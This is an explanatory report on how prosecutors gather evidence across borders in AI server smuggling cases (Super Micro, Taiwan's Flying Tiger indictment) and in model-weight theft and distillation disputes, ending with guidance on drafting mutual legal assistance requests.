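The table lists the main evidence, based on the department's announcement, Gerut's article and *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. The last column is partly inference, because prosecutors have not said where they found most of the evidence.

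| Evidence | What it allegedly shows | Where it probably was |
|---|---|---|
| Texts and encrypted messages | Quantities to order, delivery addresses in China, ways to deceive compliance staff | Phones in the United States, Taiwan and Southeast Asia |
| Orders and end-user papers | Company-1 falsely presented as the user | Super Micro's files |
| Lease agreements | Data centre space that Company-1 did not have | Super Micro's files |
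| Audit records and photographs | Replicas in place of the servers | Super Micro's files |
| Payments | Money for the servers, which passed through New York | American banks |
| Shipping records | The journey to Taiwan and Company-1, then the repacking | Super Micro's files; a logistics firm abroad |
| Surveillance video | Sun and another broker relabelling replicas | A warehouse that Company-1 rented |

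American prosecutors could get much of this with a subpoena or search warrant. The charges also reduce the need for Chinese records, because all three men are charged with conspiracy. Prosecutors must prove that the men agreed to export servers without a licence, but not that each server arrived. A message giving a delivery address in China can therefore be more useful than a Chinese customs form, and it is much easier to get.

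The video and the logistics firm's papers were probably abroad, and the public record does not show how investigators got them. When New York prosecutors announced the charges, they thanked the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, the American central authority for legal assistance, but no foreign government. That office also handles extraditions, so it may have been helping with Chang, who was then a fugitive. The United States has a legal assistance treaty with Thailand, which it could have used if Company-1 is in Bangkok. But the warehouse's owner or somebody at Company-1 could have handed over the video without any request between governments.

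The department sometimes credits foreign authorities. *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, And Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage*, its 2018 announcement of charges over trade secrets stolen from an American chip company, said near the top that Taiwan's authorities had assisted. The Liaw announcement has no similar line, which is weak evidence that no government helped much. Another possible reason is that Thailand's government might have preferred not to appear in a press release about a company important to its AI plans.

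The indictment quoted Liaw's messages before the FBI arrested him, so investigators already had them. The messages could have come from an earlier search of a phone or from another person in the conversation.

### Replicas for the inspectors

Super Micro's compliance staff noticed how quickly Company-1's purchases were growing. They held up some shipments and began an audit in late 2024. According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor from within Super Micro. He also allegedly helped produce the false leases.

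A stricter audit followed in August 2025. By then, prosecutors say, the real servers had gone to China, so the defendants filled Company-1's warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. Sun planned for about 100 workers, with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus from their hotel. During the audit, a Super Micro compliance employee was allegedly elsewhere, at entertainment that Company-1 had paid for. Liaw replied "That's spectacular!" when Sun reported that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses.

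In December 2025 BIS sent an officer to carry out a post-shipment verification. Before the visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker removing serial number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them to replicas and their boxes. Sun allegedly introduced himself to the officer as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm.

Comparing the serial numbers on the labels would expose a company that had simply borrowed servers for an inspection, but it might not have exposed the replicas here because the labels could have been genuine. The officer would have needed to choose some servers at random, switch them on and read the serial numbers stored in the hardware, a test that a replica cannot pass. It was also odd that a company that apparently needed thousands of AI servers had left them in boxes for months.

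Even so, the visit helped prosecutors because the officer could testify about what Sun said, whatever the officer believed at the time. Lying to an American official can be a crime in itself, and BIS did not need Company-1's government to supply that evidence.

### A guilty plea and a postponed trial

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to an obstruction count and to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States.

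Sun pleaded guilty under an agreement with prosecutors, who have not disclosed whether he will cooperate. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that his sentencing is set for 8 September 2027. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, about six months before Sun's sentencing. Courts often wait to sentence a defendant who may testify, so the dates suggest cooperation but do not prove it. If Sun testifies, he can describe the warehouses and the people who worked there, which would make some of the missing foreign records less important.

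If Chang is in Taiwan, the United States may never be able to try him, because the two have no extradition treaty. Taiwan's prosecutors could charge him themselves, but they would probably need some of the American evidence.

### Seventeen defendants in six investigations

In its November 2026 statement on Megaspeed, the US Department of Justice said it had charged 17 defendants in six separate investigations of chip smuggling under the Trump administration. It did not list them. The Liaw case presumably accounts for three of the defendants, and three other cases are probably among the six.

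Alan Hao Hsu, from the Houston area, pleaded guilty over a scheme to export $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Prosecutors called his conviction the first in an AI diversion case. They said that he had received more than $50 million in wire transfers linked to China. The authorities seized some of the chips before they left the United States and arrested two other people in a related case.

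Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, was arrested on 1 October 2026 on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million through Malaysia and Singapore. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes bank records, emails and an order for 27 servers with Nvidia's H100 chips. A packing list showed Kuala Lumpur as the destination for those 27 servers.

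In another case, the Department of Justice charged a Chinese national and two Americans over attempts to buy servers through companies in Thailand. One of the Americans, named English, ordered servers in October 2023, including 600 that needed a particular company's chips. The chip maker tried to verify the end user in Thailand but could not, and the sale fell through. English later signed an end-user statement for 500 more servers, this time involving a second Thai company, but that deal also failed.

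These four cases involve ten people, so the department must be counting others. In all four, a suspect or a supplier in the United States left orders, messages or payment records that American investigators could get without foreign help. This may partly explain why Megaspeed, whose executives and servers were mostly in Asia, had not faced charges by early December. Schemes run entirely from abroad are harder to prosecute in the United States, so these prosecutions do not reliably show which smuggling routes are most common.

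### The order in Taiwan

Prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people on 24 August 2026. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) lists a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch and the chief executive of Albatron, a Super Micro distributor. The others include the president of Flying Tiger Technology (the supposed user of the servers) and employees or heads of firms that handled data centre space, customs clearance and trade. A second Flying Tiger executive is still at large. No one is a defendant in both the American and the Taiwanese cases.

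The servers contained B300 chips, a newer Nvidia model than those in the American indictment. To buy them, a company had to be on Nvidia's whitelist, provide documents on the end user and end use, and agree not to resell them. For orders of more than eight, staff from Nvidia and Super Micro also had to inspect the site.

Flying Tiger allegedly said it would install 130 servers in space rented from Chief Telecom, a data centre company in Taiwan. Prosecutors say the defendants knew the site did not have enough electricity or bandwidth for that many servers. According to TNW (2026), the Nvidia manager and a Super Micro employee took "unsuspecting" colleagues there and concealed that Flying Tiger had never leased enough space. The manager then reported the inspection as complete, and Super Micro approved the sale.

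This deception needed no replicas because the visitors saw a real data centre before the servers arrived. 130 servers at 10 kilowatts each would need at least 1.3 megawatts, so the inspectors could have asked the electricity company whether the site had that much spare power. Asking Chief Telecom might not have helped, since one of its project managers is among the defendants.

### Forgery and disloyal employees

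The forgery charge is based on end-user documents stating that the servers would stay in Taiwan. Prosecutors can check that claim against the data centre's lease, the shipping papers and the servers' absence. As in Singapore's fraud cases, they do not have to prove that anyone needed an American licence.

Under Taiwan's Criminal Code, people who manage someone else's business commit breach of trust if they violate their duties, either for illegal gain or to harm the person they work for, and cause that person a loss. The offence fits the charges against the Nvidia and Super Micro managers, who allegedly used their positions to get a forbidden sale approved. The other defendants can presumably be guilty only as their accomplices.

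The loss may be the hardest part to prove, because Super Micro apparently received payment for the servers. Prosecutors say the defendants raised the companies' compliance costs and damaged their reputations, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan indicts nine over alleged illegal export of AI servers to China*. A defendant could reply that the sale made money for his employer, but that would not answer the forgery charge.

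Taiwan's penalties are also lighter than those in the United States. Prosecutors there want the maximum of five years for four defendants, whereas Liaw faces up to 20 years on the US export conspiracy charge alone. The potential profits were high. Prosecutors say the Flying Tiger executive who is still at large received more than $21.2 million from reselling 74 servers, or about $286,000 each.

### Which countries have the missing records?

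The 74 servers allegedly reached Chinese buyers by three routes, and customs officers stopped the other 56. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) gives the numbers for each route. The reports do not mention a request from Taiwan to another government. The table lists the records Taiwan would need to trace each group further.

| Servers | Route | Missing records | Who has them | Known request |
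|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Through Indonesia | Importer, onward customs declaration and payment | Indonesian customs and banks | None |
| 16 | Directly to China | Import declaration and final user | Chinese customs and the buyer | None |
| 8 | Through Japan and Hong Kong | The Japanese company's accounts; declarations in both places | Japan and Hong Kong | None |
| 56 | Stopped in Taiwan on the way to Japan | The Japanese buyer's orders and resale plans | Japan | None |

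Indonesia matters most because two-thirds of the exported servers passed through it. Taiwan has no legal assistance treaty with Indonesia, but the reported search of Megaspeed's subsidiary suggests that Indonesian police may help without one. Taiwan has less diplomatic influence than the United States, but it could ask for something simple, such as the customs declarations for 50 servers with known serial numbers.

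Japan looks like the easiest place to get help. Some of the defendants set up a company there that helped move the eight servers, according to AP. If the other 56 were going to the same company, its bank records might show who the next buyer was. Japan also restricts technology exports to China, so it has little political reason to refuse.

A judicial assistance agreement that Taiwan and China signed in 2009 gives Taiwan a formal way to ask about the 16 servers sent directly, but China is unlikely to help.

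Taiwan's prosecutors could bring charges without these foreign records because most of the alleged lies, and the people accused of telling them, were in Taiwan. The prosecutors may have learned the routes from the defendants' messages or the customs broker's files. Foreign records would matter more if the prosecutors wanted to find the final users or help another government prosecute the intermediaries.

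Customs officers noticed irregularities in the paperwork for the last 56 servers and kept them in Taiwan, something neither the indictments nor the company inspections did. If the officers had waited for a reply from Japan before acting, those servers might have reached China too.

### What a supplier can hand over

Super Micro said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it was fully cooperating with the American investigation. It later attributed the arrests of two former employees in Taiwan to its cooperation there. It denied reports that investigators had raided its offices, and said it had given police access to the workstations and devices of employees under investigation. Nvidia said it would work with Taiwan's authorities. After Lui's arrest, it added that its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions, according to NDTV Profit's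 *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

A supplier can provide the order, the end-user statement, the serial numbers and its employees' emails without waiting for a treaty request, even if the files are in another country. It can also refuse a sale, as the failed Thai orders show. Refusing the sale is better than prosecuting afterward, because no government then has to find the servers.

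But voluntary help is most reliable where the government could compel it anyway. Police in Taiwan could have seized the workstations that Super Micro let them examine, and American courts have jurisdiction over the company's headquarters. Singapore had less power over records in California, which may help explain its dispute with the company. According to Patel, the company also received a grand jury subpoena in the United States. This does not necessarily mean that it had refused to cooperate, since companies sometimes prefer to have a legal order before they disclose customers' records.

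A supplier's files can also mislead investigators. In both cases, people inside the companies allegedly helped falsify the checks, so the files contained a successful audit of 2,107 replicas and a completed inspection of a site that could not hold the servers. Photographs and attendance lists from the audits are more useful than the audits' conclusions.

Super Micro also has its own interests to protect. It says the defendants deceived it, and its independent directors have started an investigation with outside lawyers and forensic accountants. In 2006, the company pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through Dubai. That case is a good reason for investigators to check the company's account against other records, though it does not show that the company knew about these sales.

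Usually only a government can obtain those other records. A supplier cannot order a bank to name the person who paid, search a customer's phone, enter a warehouse by force, or see what a customer told foreign officials. In the Lui case, an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 servers had gone to China. Those shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, before Malaysia required export permits for such chips, so the official may have had no reason to act. American investigators have the email, but Malaysia would have to explain why the official received it and whether anyone there looked into the shipment.

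## Stolen model weights and copied models

Smuggling an AI server into China means moving a machine that weighs about 130 kilograms and has a serial number, while stealing an AI model only requires copying a file. The file contains the model weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. Freight companies and customs services don't handle the copy, so they have no record of it.

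As of early December 2026, no company or government seems to have confirmed the theft of a leading model's weights. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in September that hackers were increasingly targeting AI assets, including weights, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. The weights of less advanced models have leaked. Meta gave its first Llama model to researchers in February 2023, and within about two weeks anyone could download a copy from file-sharing sites.

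The cases closest to the theft of model weights are a Google engineer's theft of technical documents and an American accusation that six Chinese companies distilled American models. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, without access to its weights. Investigators need different evidence to prove distillation than to prove theft, and distillation may not be a crime.

### A terabyte in 22 hours

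A model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte if each parameter is one byte. That is eight trillion bits, so copying it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. Copying it takes less than 15 minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, which is ordinary in a data centre.

Copying the same terabyte over 30 days takes only about three megabits a second, roughly as much as a video stream, so an alarm triggered by unusually large transfers might not go off. An employee could also avoid the network and carry the data out of the building on a pocket-sized drive.

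In a chip case, investigators hurry because the suspect may move the servers. After a theft of weights, the copy has probably left the country before anybody asks for help, and investigators must hurry because the records of where it went will soon be deleted. A careful thief would first send the file to a rented server in a third country. The company that owns the server would know who rented it, how the customer paid and which IP addresses connected to it, but such companies often delete their logs after 30 or 90 days. Singapore takes about ten weeks on average to carry out a complex formal request, which would be too late if the company keeps its logs for two months.

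The first request should therefore be to preserve the logs, even if the requesting state does not yet know whether it will need them.

### Preserving logs in another country

The main treaty for sharing evidence about stolen model weights is the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention, which about 80 countries have joined. Under Article 29, one member can ask another to make a company keep its stored data for at least 60 days while the asking state prepares a formal request. The asking state must name the investigating authority, summarise the offence, identify the data, explain why it needs them, and state that it intends to send a formal request.

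Because the company keeps the data but does not hand them over at this stage, members generally cannot require dual criminality before preserving them, though the convention lets members reserve that right for some offences. Under Article 30, if the logs show that the traffic came through a provider in another country, the requested state must quickly disclose enough to identify that provider. Investigators can then send the next preservation request without waiting for the first formal request to finish.

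Article 35 requires each member to have a contact point that answers at any hour, and together these form the 24/7 network. The network is useful only if the logs are in a member's territory. The United States and Japan have joined the convention, but China has not, and apparently neither have Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia. The G7 countries run a similar network that is open to states outside the convention and has included Singapore.

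In the United States, the police can make a provider preserve records for 90 days by sending a letter, without a judge's approval, and can renew the demand once. A foreign investigator can ask American officials to send such a letter. The victim can also write directly to the hosting company abroad, which may agree to keep the logs.

A newer treaty, the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, might eventually cover more of the relevant countries. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and more than 60 states, including China, Russia and the United Kingdom but not the United States, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth state ratifies it, and apparently had not done so by December 2026.

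The UN treaty has its own 24/7 network. It also covers electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, so states could use it in some smuggling cases. If both China and the requesting state ratified it, the requesting state could use the treaty as the legal basis for a request about stolen weights. But China could still refuse on grounds such as sovereignty or security, and Chinese law would still require official approval before anyone gives evidence to a foreign country.

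### What the records can show

Most evidence that model weights were stolen is in the records of their owner, the companies that carried or stored the copy, or whoever received it.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who usually has it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Which account opened the weights, when and from where | The owner or its cloud provider | Somebody else may have used the account |
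| Transfer volumes | That about a terabyte left the network | The owner and network providers | Backups look similar, and slow copying may not stand out |
| Account and payment records | Who rented the server that received the copy | Hosting companies and banks, often abroad | False names and stolen cards |
| File hashes | That two files are identical | The owner and whoever finds the copy | Any change to the file changes the hash |
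| Statistical tests | That one model derives from another | Anyone with both sets of weights, or sometimes access to both models | They do not show who made the copy |

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If police find a file on a rented server with the same hash as the missing weights, it is almost certainly the same file. But if the thief has changed even one of the trillion numbers in the weights, the hash will be completely different, and investigators will have to compare the models themselves.

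### Testing whether one model came from another

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares two sets of weights. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of interchangeable units. Shuffling the units along with their connections does not change the model's answers, so their order is arbitrary and comes from the random numbers used to start training. Two models that started from different random numbers have unrelated orders, even if they learned from the same data. A model made by further training another one keeps the original order.

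The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the matched units are in the same positions. Zhu and colleagues tried it on all 210 pairs of 21 public models, and it correctly separated the 69 related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones. For the related pairs, the probability of such a close match by chance was too small for the computer to represent. The test also confirmed that a model leaked from the French company Mistral was derived from Meta's Llama 2.

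The test still detected the connection after ordinary further training, even in a model that had been trained on another 750 billion tokens (pieces of text), more than a third of the amount used to train the original.

However, a thief can defeat this test by shuffling the units, which is quick and doesn't reduce performance. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that compares two sets of connections which a thief would have to shuffle together. It still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch. They cannot prove its error rate mathematically and can only show that it behaved as expected on the unrelated pairs, so a defence lawyer would probably challenge it in court.

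Both tests need the suspect model's weights. If the thief keeps the stolen model on his own servers and sells access to it, investigators can only send it prompts and read its replies. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that works with this limited access. The test gives the suspect model and the possible original thousands of random prompts and counts how often both produce the same next word. It then compares that rate with how often the suspect model matches unrelated models.

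With 3,000 prompts and a collection of more than 600 models, this test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 per cent of the models it flagged were derived from the model it named. An investigator who already suspects a particular original should make fewer false accusations, because almost every positive result in that version of the test was correct. But the largest models tested had four billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. Heavy retraining could also make the test miss a derived model, and Nikolić and colleagues did not test it against deliberate evasion.

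A test that compares models' answers may also confuse theft with distillation, since a model trained on another's outputs could agree with it unusually often. Zhu and colleagues' tests avoid this confusion because they classify a distilled model as independent if its training started from its own random weights. For the same reason, they cannot prove distillation.

A public dispute in 2025 showed why these results need a baseline. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of a Huawei model and an Alibaba model, and Huawei denied copying. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that people argued about the number for days until somebody showed that unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. The paper's own tool produced no false positives in 107 comparisons of unrelated models, but with a sample of that size the true false-positive rate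 could still be nearly 3 per cent.

A positive result does not prove theft by itself, because many companies publish their weights for others to build on. It is much stronger evidence when the owner has never released the weights, because somebody must have obtained a copy. Investigators can then return to the access logs to find out who.

### Linwei Ding and the Google files

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the systems it uses to train AI models. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account. The files covered Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. They apparently did not include model weights. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 files, while NDTV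 Profit reports that a 2025 indictment alleged more than 1,000.

The original indictment alleged that Ding pasted material from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. A search for matching hashes would have missed the PDFs because they were new files.

American investigators could get most of the evidence without help from abroad. Google owned the laptop and the network, and ran the cloud service where Ding stored the files. It also had records of his office badge, which an intern used to make Ding appear to be at work when he was in China. His first upload was about 19 months before he left Google, so if he had used a foreign hosting company that deleted its logs after 90 days, much of this evidence would have been gone.

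Some of the conduct took place in China, where Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a start-up called Rongshu and founded his own company, Zhisuan. But he left traces of this in documents he wrote. In one Zhisuan document, he claimed "experience with Google's ten-thousand-card computational power platform" and proposed to replicate and upgrade it.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August.

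To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Chhabria found too little evidence of that knowledge or intent between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding applied to a Chinese government programme for overseas experts only in late 2023, after the uploads.

If Ding was in touch with officials in 2022, Chinese records of their messages might have shown what he intended at the time. But nobody has shown that such messages exist, and an engineer looking for investors in China may have no government contacts.

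On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison for the trade secret offences. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for such a systematic theft. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US State Department sanctioned his business network of five Chinese entities, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Banks may now avoid these companies, but the companies still have whatever they learned from Google's files.

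### Which law did the thief break?

Trade secret law is probably the best basis for an American prosecution over stolen weights. It covers information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner took reasonable steps to protect it. It can apply to conduct abroad if the thief is an American citizen or permanent resident, or if part of the crime took place in the United States. Copying weights from a server in California should meet the second condition, wherever the thief was.

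Not every country treats the theft of trade secrets as a crime. World Trade Organization rules require members to protect trade secrets, but a member can do this by letting the owner sue. Japan and Taiwan punish the theft as a crime, whereas in Singapore it is mainly a civil matter. A request to search premises in Singapore would have a better chance of success if it described unauthorised access to a computer, which is a crime there and in most other countries. This approach works well against a hacker but is harder to use against an employee like Ding, whose job gave him access to at least some of what he took.

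The United States also had an export control on weights for a few months. In January 2025, BIS published a rule that would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In May, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it. No new control on weights seems to have taken effect since. A company may still need a licence to send unpublished weights to a buyer on the Entity List or for certain military uses.

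Losing the rule should make little difference when someone steals weights, because trade secret law already covers the theft. It matters more when the owner agrees to the transfer. If an American company sold its weights to a partner in Singapore, which passed them on to China with the company's consent, no trade secret would have been stolen. Under the rule, the lack of a licence could have been the only offence. Even then, Singapore had no matching control, so dual criminality would have been an obstacle to a search there.

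### Six companies and billions of tokens

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory on distillation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of using millions of requests to extract billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. In April a White House official had made a similar accusation against mostly China-based actors in a memo to federal agencies, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported.

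The accused companies allegedly sent questions to the American companies' models, as any customer can, and trained their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. Nobody in this account broke into a company to copy its weights. The agencies recognise distillation as a legitimate research technique, but they object to the scale and to the use of false or shared accounts to get around the American companies' terms of use and geographic restrictions. Resellers known as "transfer stations" allegedly passed on the requests and concealed where they came from.

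The useful records are about customers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs, including accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limit, and groups of accounts that behave alike. A busy software company could produce some of these patterns too, so they are more useful for choosing which accounts to examine than as proof.

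Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a single customer. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that it linked the accounts to specific laboratories through internet addresses, data attached to the requests and the infrastructure they used, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same behaviour. Because Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for chip export controls, a foreign government would want to see the logs.

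The advisory gives such a government less to check. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, it lists the American models they allegedly used, approximate dates and the skills they wanted to copy, but no account names or internet addresses. Its dates also conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before any of the Claude models on the list existed, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5, which is also on the list, until August. DeepSeek later updated both of its models, so the agencies may have meant the updates. If they sent the same list to a foreign police force, though, DeepSeek's lawyers could easily challenge it by pointing to these dates.

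The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI published for anyone to download and use, so Moonshot could probably have used it without deceiving anyone.

### What the agencies asked for

The advisory's three main recommendations are for American AI companies to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and compare findings with cloud providers and resellers. The agencies also want allied nations to share information, but they do not ask any government to take a specific step, such as searching a particular company or preserving particular records.

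Altering the answers could produce evidence of copying as well as degrade the copied model. If a provider gave one group of accounts a distinctive way of phrasing a solution, and a Chinese model later used the same phrasing, the provider would have some proof that the model had learned from those accounts. The provider would need a dated record of which accounts received which answers. Altering answers could also harm an innocent customer, since the agencies recommend doing it on suspicion and, according to Help Net Security, without telling the customer.

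Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but he did not say when distillation becomes theft.

### China's reply

China's commerce ministry answered the next day, calling the accusation baseless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that AI companies use worldwide. It said Washington was applying a double standard because American developers had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry also accused the United States of trying to monopolise computing power, according to the translation in the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according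 to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

American and Chinese officials had already discussed distillation in July, when the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). No public report suggests that the American officials shared account records or asked for an investigation of a particular company. In September, shortly before a planned meeting between President Trump and Xi Jinping, China's commerce ministry said it was willing to hold talks on AI with the United States.

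The ministry is right that the practice is common. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. But this does not answer the allegation about the accounts, because a company can use a lawful technique and still lie about who it is to get the data. The comparison with Chinese models is also weak where their developers published the weights and allowed others to build on them, because an American company can then use those models without deceiving anyone.

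Investigators can pursue the false accounts more easily than the distillation. Breaking a website's terms of use is normally a matter for a civil court, and the outputs of a model that anyone can pay to use may not qualify as trade secrets. But a reseller that opens thousands of accounts under false names may be committing fraud in the country where it operates. If the reseller were in Singapore, police could consider the same fraud charge as in the Nvidia server cases. They would need the sign-up forms, payment records and login addresses from the American company, and could then ask local banks who had paid.

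## What a request about chips or model weights could contain

Prosecutors who need evidence from abroad can start from a published form. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime's *Mutual Legal Assistance Request Writer Tool* guides them through drafting step by step, though the tool's web page has listed it as undergoing a technical upgrade. Singapore's Attorney-General's Chambers publishes sample forms and checklists for requests to Singapore. Nobody seems to have written a form for AI servers or model weights, but the existing ones are fairly easy to adapt.

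### The fields of a request

The table below is based on section 19 of Singapore's *Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters Act 2000*, which lists what every foreign request must contain. Some of the additions to that list come from the Council of Europe's *Model request form for mutual assistance in criminal matters*.

| Field | What to write | Does Singapore's Act require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sender and addressee | The investigating authority and the requested state's central authority | Yes |
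| Purpose | The offence under investigation and the kind of help needed | Yes |
| Facts | A numbered list, with the basis for each fact and a confidence level | A summary, but no confidence levels |
| Goods | Model, quantity, serial numbers, invoice and air waybill numbers | A description, if the request is to trace property |
| Parties | Names, aliases, passport or company numbers, and each party's role | Details of a suspect, if the request is to find one |
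| Law | The offence and maximum penalty at home, and the local offence it may match | The first part only |
| Acts requested | One record, one holder and one date range per line | The nature of the help |
| Form of the evidence | Any certificate or format that the court at home needs | Yes |
| Limits on use | A promise to use the material only in this case, and any need for secrecy, with reasons | Yes |
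| Urgency and reply date | What will be lost, and when | A reply period, but no reason |
| Contact | A named investigator and lawyer, and references for earlier contacts | No |
| Annex | Sanctions listings | No |

Singapore's Attorney-General must refuse to seek a court order for documents if the conduct under investigation would not have been a "Singapore offence". Singapore's Act limits that term to drug dealing, offences on a schedule, and offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The fraud charge in the Nvidia server cases qualifies because it carries up to 20 years. A false customs declaration might not, so a prosecutor should check the penalty before basing a request on one.

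A Singapore court also needs reasonable grounds to suspect a specified person of committing or benefiting from the foreign offence, and to believe that the documents will be of substantial value to the case. The request should therefore name a suspect and explain what each record would prove. Bank records should be a separate item, because only the High Court can order a bank to produce them and the other records need not wait for that order.

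The Attorney-General must also refuse to obtain anything the requesting state could reasonably get by other means. The UK government's *Request for mutual legal assistance in criminal matters* similarly tells foreign authorities that formal requests are generally for material police contacts cannot obtain. Company register extracts and voluntary statements therefore belong in an earlier, informal request.

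The promise to limit how the evidence is used has to cover every charge the prosecutor expects to bring. If a prosecutor is considering both fraud and unlicensed export, the request should list them separately, so that the requested state can help with the fraud charge even if it has no law equivalent to the export charge.

Singapore asks requesting states how soon they want an answer, but nothing happens if the deadline passes. BIS could threaten to blacklist Chinese companies when its deadlines expired, but a prosecutor cannot threaten a foreign justice ministry in this way. A deadline is more useful if the request gives a reason for it, for example that the landlord erases its camera footage after 60 days. The request could also ask for an acknowledgement within a week and for each record as soon as it is ready. A draft UN treaty text on the Cyber Policy Portal allows states to make urgent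 requests orally, if they agree to this, and confirm them in writing.

### Sanctions listings in an annex

If a suspect is on a sanctions or trade list, the annex should give the government or body that listed it, the date of listing, the published grounds and the listing's legal force in the requested state. An entry for an invented company in Singapore might read: "US Commerce Department, Entity List, 3 March 2026. Grounds: risk of diversion to China. No legal force in Singapore."

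The central authority's lawyers will already know that a listing has no force, so admitting it should do little to weaken the request and will make them more likely to trust the other facts. The annex should also disclose when one government copied a name from another's list.

Keeping listings out of the request's main text lets a judge read it as an ordinary fraud case. This is useful in Singapore, which must refuse requests about offences of a political character. But a UN listing can make the conduct a crime in the requested state, so it should also appear in the field for local law.

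### Ninety missing servers

Suppose a manufacturer in state A sells 120 servers, each with eight AI chips, to a cloud company in state B. The shipping papers and the end-user statement give one rented data centre as the destination. In June, officers from A visit with the company's consent and find 30 servers, so 90 servers, with 720 chips, are missing. The meter on the company's racks shows 0.3 megawatts, which fits 30 busy servers drawing about 10 kilowatts each. All 120 would draw about 1.2 megawatts.

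One real case may involve a much larger gap of this kind. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that Bloomberg's reporting suggests Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported. Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers.

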